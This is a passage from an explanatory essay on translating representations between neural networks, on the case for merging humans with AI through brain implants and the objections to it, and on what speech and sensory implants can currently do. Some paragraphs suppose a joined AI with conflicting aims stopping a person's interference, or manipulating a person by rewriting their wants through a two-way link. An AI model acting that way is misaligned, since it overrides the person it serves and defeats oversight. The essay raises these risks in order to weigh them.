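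When two models were built on different bases, the translation of a text was closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases. The translations also preserved some of the texts' content. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues could recover information from up to 80% of a set of company emails using only the translated representations.

The relationship between these models turns out to be simple. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got similar or better results with a linear translator:

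1. Group each model's representations into about 20 clusters, which serve as landmarks.
2. Match the clusters by finding the pairing that makes the similarities among one model's clusters agree best with those among the other's. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times to reduce the effect of mistakes.
3. Describe each text by its similarity to the matched clusters, as with anchors, and pair it with the average of the texts in the other model that have the most similar descriptions.
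4. Find the rotation that best fits these rough pairs, use it to find better pairs, and repeat.

Dar used 60,000 sentences, holding some back for testing and dividing the rest between the two models with no overlap. The correct match ranked first 96–100% of the time. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec.

Results were much worse further from the training conditions. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia text. When they tested it on medical records, accuracy between models with different bases ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation into CLIP, which had learned from pictures as well as text, was right at most 35% of the time. Training was unstable, so they had to choose the best of several attempts. In one test, cutting one model's share of the training texts from a million to 50,000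 lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%.

Matching pictures with words is harder still. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Schnaus and colleagues that did this without paired examples. With ten categories, few enough to check every pairing, the best match was sometimes entirely correct. A method meant for larger problems classified 51.1% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to real collections of pictures and text. Unpaired translation depends on both models representing the same items as similar. Two text models match much more closely in this respect than a vision model and a language model do, so the objection is weaker for them.

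### One rotation for both images and text

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, studied models that encode both pictures and captions, including CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. They looked for an *orthogonal* map, meaning a rotation or reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles. Given the same pictures encoded by two models, a standard formula finds the map Q that minimises

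Σᵢ ‖ f̃(xᵢ) − Q f(xᵢ) ‖²

Here f(xᵢ) and f̃(xᵢ) are the two models' representations of picture i, each with that model's average subtracted. On photographs of cats and dogs, the map raised the average cosine between the two representations of a picture from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9.

The same map also worked for text, although Gupta and colleagues had fitted it only to pictures. This is surprising because these models keep pictures and captions in separate regions, so a map that fits one region could be wrong in the other. The explanation is that both models learn to score how well a picture matches a caption. Write g and g̃ for their representations of text, and suppose the two models give the same scores:

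f(x) · g(y) = f̃(x) · g̃(y)

If f̃(x) = Q f(x), the right-hand side is Q f(x) · g̃(y). Rotating both vectors by Q⁻¹ doesn't change their dot product, so this equals f(x) · Q⁻¹g̃(y). If it matches the left-hand side on a varied enough set of pictures, then g(y) = Q⁻¹g̃(y), so g̃(y) = Q g(y). In practice the scores agree only approximately, so the map is approximate too.

Pictures from 10 to 15 categories were enough to find a map that also worked on other categories. More flexible translators matched the pictures better but did worse on text, because they had learned distortions that held only for pictures. Gupta and colleagues tested mainly whether the map preserved categories, and did not establish that it improves finer kinds of search. All the models had learned from pictures with captions, so the result is good evidence that similar training produces similar codes, but little evidence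 about systems with very different training.

### When unlike networks fit together

Pope cited stitching as evidence that training leaves networks little room to differ. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two halves encode entirely different things. They trained one network to tell ten plain colours apart and another to read greyscale digits. They joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers and trained the stitching layer to map each colour to a digit. On pictures that contained colours but no digits, the joined network got 100% of the colours right, wherever they made the cut. The digit network scored 99.0% on digits.

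The table shows the highest accuracy in three other tests, next to the receiving network's accuracy on its own task.

| Source of the representation | Receiving network | Joined | Receiving network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in clusters | ImageNet classifier | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet classifier | Birdsong classifier | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Classifier trained on pictures without their usual textures | ImageNet classifier | 49.2% | 76.1% |

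Smith and colleagues think the joins worked largely because the representations formed clear clusters. A linear map with enough inputs can generally send ten cluster centres to any ten places, whatever the clusters stand for. Accuracy fell when they added noise that made the clusters overlap, which fits this explanation. The position of the join also mattered, as the birdsong join beat the original network only at the last cut, just before the final classification.

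*Model Stitching* (2023) had already given reason for caution when Hernandez and colleagues found, to their surprise, that they could stitch late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another. They suggested that networks might keep more detail about the picture than people usually assume. Smith and colleagues' results suggest another possible explanation, that the stitching layer only needs groups it can relabel.

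These tests differed partly from ordinary stitching, because the stitching layer learned a new task with an arbitrary mapping between colours and digits. But Smith and colleagues also tried a more usual set-up, in which each digit appeared on a background of a matching colour, and a front half trained to use colour still worked with a back half trained to use shape. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* replies that standard stitching fails here because it doesn't account for which changes in the input each network ignores. For instance, the colour network treats a 3 and an 8 on red alike, while the digit network does not. Changing the shape and the colour separately would reveal this difference.

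Successful stitching is therefore weak evidence that two networks have converged. The orthogonal maps are stronger evidence because a rotation can't move clusters to arbitrary places, and because Gupta and colleagues tested theirs on text they hadn't used to find the rotation.

The colour experiment is more encouraging for someone who only wants to connect two systems, since it shows that a connection can be useful even when the systems are not much alike. But the connection carried only a choice among ten groups. If the joined network were given an 8 on the colour assigned to 0, it would probably output 0, because the colour network had never learned to pass on shapes.

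### From frozen networks to a brain

Different internal structures don't rule out a connection between an AI system and a brain. An encoding model is already a linear translator from a network to a brain, although it only predicts brain activity. Producing that activity would be harder, because the experiments with artificial networks had several advantages that a brain doesn't offer.

The researchers could read every unit in a layer and replace the whole layer's activity with the translator's output. They could also train a stitching layer on the task by sending the error back through the receiving network to find how each of the stitching layer's weights should change. Nobody can do that with a living brain, so a translator into one would have to learn from recordings of its activity or from how the person responds.

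Examples would also be scarce. Stitching used large sets of labelled pictures, and even the quicker method of unpaired translation used tens of thousands of sentences. The brain-scan studies typically recorded responses to only a few thousand photographs or videos, and people's neural codes differ, so one person's data might not work for another. Gupta and colleagues needed just ten to fifteen categories, which is more hopeful, but their two models were already almost rotations of each other.

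Finally, both networks were frozen while the translator learned. A brain keeps changing, so a translator that works this month may need refitting later. The brain's ability to change could also help, since a person might learn to use an imperfect signal, which a frozen network cannot do.

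## The proposal to merge humans with AI, and the arguments against it

Some people who build advanced AI want to connect it to human brains because they think people will otherwise be left behind. Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, in 2016. The fullest account of his reasons is still *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which Tim Urban wrote for his blog Wait But Why in 2017 after long conversations with Musk.

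Musk expects AI to far surpass human abilities and doubts that anyone will stop it. He also thinks people are already part machine, with a digital "tertiary layer" of phones, laptops and software added to the limbic system, which produces drives and emotions, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. He considers the connection to the digital layer too slow, because people type with two thumbs and have to put each idea into words that lose much of its detail. If an implant made the connection fast enough, an AI system could become part of the person's mind, and its answers would feel like their own ideas. If the connection stays slow, the AI remains separate, which Musk thinks makes it more likely to turn against people. He also hopes that if billions of people each had an AI extension, no single person or system could take control.

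Musk made the same case in *Transcript for Elon Musk* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024). He said that for an AI that communicates at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He suggested that people might still matter as a "source of will". In his analogy, the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but works largely to satisfy it, and an AI might serve people in the same way. *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes him telling a court in April that "AI-human symbiosis" could produce an AI that is better for humanity.

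Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The essay doesn't mention bandwidth, and it counts both electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot as possible forms of merging.

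Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence through safe interfaces with much higher bandwidth than today's.

### What the proposal assumes

Put together, the case for merging as a way to stay safe from advanced AI has six premises:

1. Slow communication is what most limits people's ability to work with AI.
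2. A direct link to the brain would make communication much faster.
3. The brain and the AI could each make use of the other's signals.
4. A person joined to an AI would keep pace with AI systems working alone.
5. The joined system would pursue the person's aims.
6. The link will be ready before AI surpasses people, or soon afterwards.

The argument that merging would make AI safer depends on all of these conditions. Even with a fast and intelligible link, the AI could still outpace people or overrule them. Altman's version doesn't require the hardware, but it does require the human and the AI to end up with compatible goals.

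### Surgery and its substitutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom criticised brain-computer interfaces as a path to superhuman intelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He began with the medical risks, which include infection, bleeding, cognitive decline and electrodes that shift out of place. In one study of people with Parkinson's disease, those with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A patient with a severe disability might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a large benefit to justify them. Bostrom thought a keyboard and screen could provide most of the benefits of an implant.

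Several companies are trying to avoid open brain surgery. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the founders of Merge Labs describe a plan to detect neural activity with ultrasound, which can reach centimetres into the brain, while current electrodes reach a few millimetres at most. Proteins attached to neurons would strengthen the signal. Delivering them would presumably take gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull. The company hopes to infer brain activity from blood flow, as fMRI does. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a third approach, in which users would snort nanoparticles.

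Surgical risk is therefore the objection that engineering is most likely to weaken, though gene therapy and nanoparticles would have their own medical risks.

### The eye's ten million bits a second

Bostrom also doubted that a faster input channel would help. The retina can already send nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from them. Someone who reads four words a second, at roughly ten bits a word, takes in only 40 bits a second, or 1/250,000 of what the eye can send. This somewhat overstates the spare capacity, because the eye sends pictures and can't use all of it for text. But people mostly read as fast as they can understand, and delivering the words faster wouldn't speed up their understanding.

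Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* (2025), another part of their book's online supplement. They write that screens already pump information from the internet into the brain.

These arguments are about input, whereas Musk complains mainly about output. People do send much less information than they take in through their eyes. Musk put the average output at under one bit a second, reasoning that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. This counts each token as one bit, but most tokens carry more, so the real figure may be slightly above one bit a second.

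How much an implant could improve on this depends on how fast people think. In Urban's article, the neuroscientist Moran Cerf estimates that people think at 30 bits a second. Someone who types 40 words a minute, at ten bits a word, already produces about seven bits a second. If Cerf's estimate is right, a perfect link would let that person communicate about four times as fast, far less than the "many orders of magnitude" that Musk expects. Musk could reply that some thoughts contain much more information. His example is a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture clearly but would need a lot of words to describe. Transmitting the mental picture directly would save a lot of time, but people mostly want things other than pictures from an AI system.

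Bostrom then argued that to use a faster input, a person would need better machinery for making sense of the information, and that this machinery includes almost the whole brain. The implant would therefore have to be a complete artificial mind, and anyone who could build one could leave it outside the skull.

This is a good argument against using implants to create superintelligence, which is the subject of Bostrom's chapter. But *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* points out that the chapter doesn't address whether such a system would share human aims. Musk assumes that companies will build the artificial mind, and wants the link so that people stay involved. Applied to his plan, the argument shows only that nearly all the extra thinking would happen in the machine.

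### The format of a thought

Even a fast link is useless if neither side can interpret the signals. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that downloading directly from one brain to another was infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that loading a skill into someone's head would likewise mean connecting it in just the right way to their existing thoughts, skills and implicit beliefs, and they think scientists are far from decoding the "data format" of any of these. An implant could store chess openings for its owner to consult, but to make the owner see at a glance that a position is dangerous, it would probably have to change the kind of brain connections that a master builds up over thousands of games.

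Urban acknowledged this difficulty too, writing that even with a perfect device connected to a million neurons, "we actually don't know how to talk to neurons".

The learned translators between artificial networks suggest that the lack of a standard format is not a barrier in principle, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim it is. But those translators transferred representations of pictures and sentences, and no one has shown that a similar translator could transfer a skill.

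### Cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if all of this worked, the joined human would still lose the race with AI. They compare the project to building cyborg horses in 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse that keeps up with a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before or around the same time as the racing car, even with a head start of two to twenty years. Engineers can redesign every part of a car, but anyone improving a horse has to work around its existing body.

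The analogy assumes that people will compete with AI at what machines do best. A defender of merging might compare the person to the driver of the car, who only has to choose where to go. This is close to Musk's "source of will", but it undermines his case for bandwidth, because a driver can control a car by sending it very little information through a steering wheel. Communicating a choice of one plan out of a million takes only 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, but understanding the plans well enough to choose is slow.

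Human slowness is a better argument than the horse comparison against the idea that merging would let people keep pace with AI. Suppose an AI system takes one minute to plan a task and a person takes ten minutes to check the plan. Together they take 11 minutes, compared with one for the AI alone. If an implant makes the person ten times as fast, the pair takes two minutes. If the AI then also becomes ten times as fast, it takes 0.1 minutes alone and 1.1 minutes with the person, so the pair is again 11 times slower than the AI alone. niplav writes that an interface offers an advantage "by a constant factor", and that further progress in AI cancels it.

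Musk's own numbers lead to the same conclusion. In 2024 he hoped implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years, but an AI communicating at a terabit per second would still be a million times faster. When Urban raised a version of this problem in 2017, Musk answered that more bandwidth would not solve everything but was "directionally correct".

### Whose aims the joined system would pursue

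Musk's comparison with the limbic system is meant to explain why a powerful AI would serve the person attached to it. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, in bodies that survived or died as a whole. An AI system has a separate history and can run without the person. If its aims conflict with the person's and the person can interfere, it has a reason to stop the interference. niplav therefore thinks merging helps only if the AI already has acceptable aims, in which case the link isn't what made it safe.

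A two-way link could make things worse. Long experience has given people some defences against manipulation through speech, but the brain has no comparable defence against signals sent directly to its neurons. If an AI's goal were to satisfy someone's limbic system, changing what the person wants might be easier than providing it. A link that only reads from the brain would avoid this danger, though the AI could still use it to learn a lot about how to persuade the person.

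The hope that many people with AI extensions would keep each other in check is more promising, because it doesn't rely on the comparison with the limbic system. But it requires that the extensions obey their owners, and that people without an implant don't fall far behind those who have one. Ordinary access to AI could spread power in much the same way without surgery.

### Which will come first

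Musk told Wait But Why that superintelligence shouldn't arrive too long before a merged interface. At the time he thought healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* rejected this estimate. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, is now working towards an implant in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Merge Labs is at an earlier stage, and its co-founder Alex Blania told Core Memory that its technology will probably take many years.

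An implant in one healthy person would also be a long way from a merger. Neuralink's team suggested in 2017 that an interface able to change the world would need to record about a million neurons at once. The maximum at the time was about 500, so reaching a million would take 11 doublings. Urban calculated that this would happen by 2034 if the number doubled every 18 months, as transistors on a chip once did. At the historical rate of one doubling every 7.4 years, it would take until the end of the century.

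By the proponents' own estimates, powerful AI will probably arrive before the interfaces do, perhaps by a wide margin. Musk testified in April 2026 that the day when AI surpasses human intelligence "is approaching fast", and Blania became interested in interfaces because he thought very capable AI might be close.

OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research in neuroscience, bioengineering and device design, which could narrow the gap between implants and AI. But AI that could solve the hard problems of neuroscience might already be dangerous, and people would need some other protection until the link was ready. A long halt in AI development, which Yudkowsky and Soares support, would give implants time to catch up. Even then, they worry that a partial understanding of the brain's data format might help AI researchers before biologists could finish decoding it.

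### What would change if AI worked like a brain

Most of these objections don't depend on AI being unlike the brain.

| Objection | If AI worked like a brain |
|---|---|
| Implants carry medical risks | No change |
| People can't digest information much faster than they already do | No change |
| Each brain has its own format | A translator might be easier to build, but every person would still need their own |
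| AI may use concepts that people lack | Much weaker |
| The person slows the pair down | No change, as long as the AI runs on faster hardware |
| The AI may have different aims | Little change, since people with similar brains often want incompatible things |
| The link will arrive too late | Little change |

Similarity between AI and human thinking would mainly help with translating between them. It would do least to support the premises most important for safety, which are that the joined system keeps human aims and keeps pace. Two people with similar brains can still be rivals, and an exact copy of a human mind running a thousand times faster would still outpace the original.

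### What remains of the case for interfaces

A link between human minds and AI could be worth building even if it didn't let people keep up with AI. The newsletter Hyperdimensional compares merging to the invention of writing, which let people examine their own thoughts and follow longer chains of reasoning, and suggests that a better user interface might be enough. A modest link might also help people supervise AI, for instance by letting them follow a system's reasoning as it happens or signal which outcomes they prefer. People can already do both with a keyboard, only more slowly, so the gain would probably be limited.

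Other aims don't involve competing with AI. Musk and the founders of Merge Labs plan to treat patients first, and Bostrom never objected to that. Blania also wants a device that "widens our own experience of the world and the universe", which could succeed however fast AI becomes. Yudkowsky and Soares support making people smarter as well. They doubt that augmented humans could ever match a superintelligence, but think such people might help find a way to avoid the danger it poses.

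The best technical reply to Bostrom is that reading from the brain may be easier than writing to it. Communication is slowest on the way out of the brain, and reading lets the computer do most of the adapting. OpenAI expects AI to interpret people's intentions from "limited and noisy signals". Hyperdimensional expresses hope for more, including access to tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't put into words.

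But a decoder can read only what the brain has already worked out. Much of the effort of writing goes into deciding what one thinks, and Musk acknowledged on the Lex Fridman Podcast that compressing an idea into a few words may help people find what matters in it. A decoder that uses AI to fill gaps in a noisy signal might also produce a fluent sentence that the person never had in mind.

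## What implants can read from and write into a brain

Implants read from the brain far better than they write to it. The best speech implant lets a paralysed man talk through a computer at about a third of normal speaking speed. Devices that send signals into the nervous system can make people hear sounds, see spots of light or feel touches. People can learn to use unfamiliar signals, but experiments on monkeys suggest that some kinds are much harder to learn than others.

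### From electrode to sentence

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one man who used a speech implant at home for 19 months. The man, known as T15, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He can move his eyes and, slightly, his neck, but only practised listeners understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays of electrodes in his speech motor cortex, which controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. The system turns his attempts to speak into text:

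1. The arrays have 256 electrodes in total, and each picks up one neuron or a few. Every 20 milliseconds, the computer records two numbers per electrode: how many electrical spikes it detected and how strong the signal was. This gives 512 numbers.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds, or phonemes, of American English.
3. A language model combines the phonemes into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen while he is still speaking.
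4. When he stops, the computer goes over the whole sentence again, and a large language model helps choose between the candidates. This typically takes 1.8 seconds, most of it for language modelling.
5. He can correct the text and have a synthetic version of his old voice read it out. Sentences that he marks as correct help to train the decoder further.

The implant detects commands to the muscles, which come after T15 has decided what to say and chosen the words.

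He spoke nearly two million words this way, at an average of 56 words a minute. When he read prompted sentences from a screen and tried to say them aloud, the system got more than 99% of the words right, but at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. In his own conversations, he rated 53.3% of sentences as completely correct and another 26.1% as mostly correct, and he corrected 12.9% himself. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so the 53.3% figure implies that roughly 94% of words were right, if errors were independent.

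The table shows how quickly the technology has improved. The earlier figures come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field. Each row describes one person, and the last two rows describe the same person, T15.

| Year | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | On the brain's surface | 50 | 15 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
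| 2023 | In the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2024 | In the cortex | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | In the cortex | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |

Implants can also decode signals other than attempted speech. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a person with a spinal cord injury who typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong, by trying to move their fingers over an imagined keyboard. Researchers at Stanford have also decoded inner speech, according to the essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*. To avoid broadcasting private thoughts, their system starts only when the person thinks the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang".

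### How much the language model contributes

The language model supplies a large part of this accuracy. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023), the study with the 125,000-word vocabulary, reported that its neural network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If a word has four phonemes and the errors are independent, 0.803⁴, or 42%, of words would have every phoneme right. With the language model, 76% of words were right. A better language model, used on the same brain recordings, raised this to 83%.

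T15 has also tried a system without a language model, described in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar et al., 2025). It turned the signals from his 256 electrodes directly into sound, so he could hear himself almost at once and vary his intonation. But people who wrote down what they heard got 43.75% of the words wrong, according to the news report *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*, while his text system had an error rate of 2.5% in 2024. The language model explains only part of the difference, because the voice system also had to produce each sound without waiting for the rest of the sentence, and listeners make mistakes of their own.

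Language models help most with sentences outside the decoder's training data. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) compared a system that converts brain activity directly to speech with one that goes through text and a language model. On sentences from the training data, their error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. On new sentences, the text-based system did better, getting 22.9% of words wrong, or 20.6% after a large language model re-ranked the candidates.

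Sensors outside the skull give a weaker signal, so decoding it depends even more on a language model. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), a decoder that combined five brain responses to each word got 74.3% of words wrong, and a language model without any brain data got 73.8% wrong. Together they made about half as many errors. The brain data helped most with verbs, and the language model helped most with small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". The language model supplied words that the decoder couldn't identify from the recordings, but neither could have produced the sentences alone.

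The drawback is that a language model biases the output toward what people usually say. Its mistakes also read like real sentences, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which T15 rated only "mostly correct". Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that when a decoder decodes words or meanings instead of sounds, the language model's predictions may outweigh the neural evidence. This would be a particular problem for someone trying to express a new or unusual idea.

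### Counting the bits in a word

Accuracy alone can be misleading when vocabularies differ. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, instead estimate how much information a system conveys about each word a person wants to say:

information per intended word = C × I

C is the chance that the system's vocabulary includes the word a person wants, and I is the average information the system conveys when it does. If the person is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words, a system with a 50-word vocabulary that never makes a mistake conveys 0.05 × log₂ 50, or 0.28 bits per word. A system that includes all 1,000 words but is right only half the time conveys 3.98 bits per word.

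For ordinary spoken English, a perfect system would convey 9.77 bits per word. Jayalath and colleagues put T15's 2024 system at 9.16 bits and the 2023 system with the same vocabulary at 7.04. The best system limited to 50 words conveys 0.66 bits, and an fMRI decoder conveys 0.36. People in the fMRI study were listening to stories, so it doesn't show that anyone could communicate that way.

The measure treats each word on its own. In a real sentence, the earlier words often make the next one easy to predict, so that word conveys less than nine bits of new information. A system can therefore score well partly because its language model predicts words well.

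### Sounds, spots and touches

Current speech implants read from the brain but send no stimulation back to the user, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implanted devices. Other implants write to the nervous system, and the most successful is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received. A microphone picks up sound, and a processor splits it into frequency bands. Each band controls the current through one of about 12 to 22 electrodes in the inner ear. High notes normally excite one end of the cochlea and low notes the other, so the electrodes follow the same order. This hearing is much coarser than normal hearing, which uses thousands of sensory cells. Many users say that voices sound robotic at first, but after months of practice most can follow speech in a quiet room.

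Visual implants also use a map. Neighbouring points in the visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the field of view, and a small current at one point makes a person see a spot of light at the matching place in their view. The map alone is not enough to produce a recognisable shape, because the timing of the stimulation also matters. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision in Sighted and Blind Humans*, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) found that people could not usually recognise a letter when several electrodes were active together, but could when the current moved from one electrode to the next, as if someone were tracing the letter on their palm.

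Electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch can make people feel pressure or tingling that seems to come from their own hand. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) connected such electrodes to sensors in a robotic hand. A man with paralysed arms controlled the hand through other electrodes in his motor cortex. With touch, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* points out that, to be useful, these sensations have to be easy to tell apart and feel the same from one day to the next.

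### Why a belief is harder to write than a sensation

All these devices depend on a known map from places in the nervous system to sensations. If a touch feels wrong, the person can say so and the researchers can adjust the current. No one has a comparable map for beliefs. Unlike a flash of light, a belief has to fit with other things the person knows. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will take another road, warn a friend and be surprised to see a car on the bridge. To insert that belief, an implant would have to change how the person responds in all these situations, and the relevant connections differ from one brain to another.

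Skills are another problem because they depend on connections that practice builds up, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's chess example. Stimulation makes neurons fire at a particular moment, which is more like feeding an input to an artificial neural network than changing its weights. Repeated stimulation can strengthen or weaken connections, but nobody knows which connections would have to change to teach someone chess.

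The closest researchers have come to inserting a belief is creating a false memory in mice. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) genetically altered mice so that neurons active while the mice explored one box would later respond to light. They then put the mice in a second box and gave them mild shocks while using light to reactivate those neurons. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there.

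This shows that direct stimulation can create a new association. But the mice already had a memory of the box and a response to shocks, and the experiment only linked the two. The researchers had marked the neurons that were active while the mice were in the box, so they didn't need to know how those neurons represented it. This method wouldn't work for an idea that a person has never had, because there would be no such neurons to mark.

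Writing the wrong signal into a brain could also do harm. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* used a language model as a stand-in for a brain and shifted its internal activity in directions that either suited the task or didn't. Unsuitable shifts harmed its performance more than suitable ones helped. Brains may be more robust than language models, so this result is only a reason to test for the same imbalance in animals.

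### Monkeys and unfamiliar controls

If engineers can't write in the brain's own code, the brain might be able to learn a code they design. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler and colleagues (2014) tested how flexibly a brain can change the patterns of activity it produces. They recorded about 90 units, each one neuron or a small group, in the motor cortex of two monkeys as the monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface, without using their arms.

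Neurons in the same area tend to vary together. About ten dimensions were enough to describe most of the shared variation among the 90 units, and Sadtler and colleagues called this smaller space the *intrinsic manifold*. A simplified case with two neurons shows how they used it. Suppose the two always fire at the same rate, so their activity can be (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3) but never (3, 1). The first control works like this:

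cursor speed = n₁ + n₂ − 4

The pattern (1, 1) moves the cursor left at a speed of 2, (3, 3) moves it right at the same speed, and (2, 2) keeps it still. The researchers can now change the control in two ways:

- **Within the manifold:** speed = 4 − n₁ − n₂. The cursor now goes the wrong way, but the monkey can fix this by producing (1, 1) where it used to produce (3, 3).
- **Outside the manifold:** speed = n₁ − n₂. Every pattern the monkey normally produces gives a speed of zero. To move the cursor, it has to make the two neurons fire at different rates.

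In the real experiment, the monkeys kept some control even after changes outside the manifold, and Sadtler and colleagues chose changes of both kinds that were about equally disruptive at first. The monkeys then practised for a few hours. They usually improved a lot under changes within the manifold, but little under those outside it.

In *Learning by neural reassociation*, Golub and colleagues (2018) found that after a few hours of practice the monkeys still produced much the same set of patterns as before, but used them for different movements. In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, Oby and colleagues (2019) gave monkeys several days to practise controls outside the manifold and introduced the change in stages. The monkeys improved by producing patterns they had not produced before. The manifold therefore limits how fast a monkey learns more than it limits what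 the monkey can eventually learn.

An AI system's internal code is likely to be the second kind of challenge. A language model's representation may have thousands of dimensions, and a person's neurons may not easily produce or follow the combinations it uses. A translator could instead convert the code into patterns the brain already produces. But the brain may already use those patterns for something else, so the person would still have to learn their new meaning.

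The experiments covered a small patch of motor cortex and tested how monkeys produce signals, so they don't directly show how well a person would learn to understand incoming ones. Cochlear implants are better evidence of that. Their users learn to understand a crude and unfamiliar version of sound within months, but they have two advantages that someone learning an AI's code would lack. The electrodes follow the ear's own layout of pitches, and the users have years of experience with speech.

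T15's experience fits the findings from monkeys, because he learned to control a cursor using activity his brain already produced. His electrodes are in speech cortex, but some neurons there also respond when he imagines moving his hand, and the researchers used these to let him move the cursor. At first he pictured himself moving a mouse. Later he stopped thinking about his hand and relied on what he called "intuition".

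### Calibration for each new brain

No two brains have matching neurons, so a decoder that works for one person usually fails for another. *Hyperalignment* finds what their codes have in common. Haxby and colleagues (2011), in *A common, high-dimensional model of the representational space in human ventral temporal cortex*, had 21 people watch *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in an fMRI scanner. At each moment of the film, the responses of a person's voxels form a list of numbers. Hyperalignment finds the rotation that best turns one person's lists into another's, by the same calculation that Gupta and colleagues used to match two models of pictures and captions. Repeating this for everyone puts all the brains into one shared space. Haxby and colleagues then tried to identify which 18-second stretch of film a person was watching by comparing that person's brain activity with data from only the other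 people. They succeeded about 70% of the time after hyperalignment, compared with about a third when they had only lined up the brains' anatomy.

People's codes for what they see are largely rotations of each other, at least at the level of detail fMRI can show. Much of what a brain translator learns from one person should therefore carry over to the next, though researchers still have to scan each new person to find that person's rotation. The result doesn't show that a rotation would connect a brain to an AI system, because all 21 brains had the same basic plan and similar experience of the world.

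Speech implants need less calibration than they used to. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity from T15 for 30 minutes on the first day, after which the decoder got 99.6% of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. After another 1.4 hours of recording, it got 90.2% right with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Two earlier systems with larger vocabularies had needed about 17 hours of data, collected over at least 13 days, and made far more mistakes.

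Brain activity and electrode positions also shift from day to day. T15's decoder learns a small correction each day and keeps adjusting while he talks, so he needs to read at most 20 practice sentences in the morning. The cursor needs about nine minutes of calibration a day. The underlying patterns were fairly stable, and speech-related activity on three of the four arrays was still similar after 18 months. Khajehnejad and colleagues stress that part of the success comes from the user changing how he speaks while the decoder learns from him.

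### Ten bits a second

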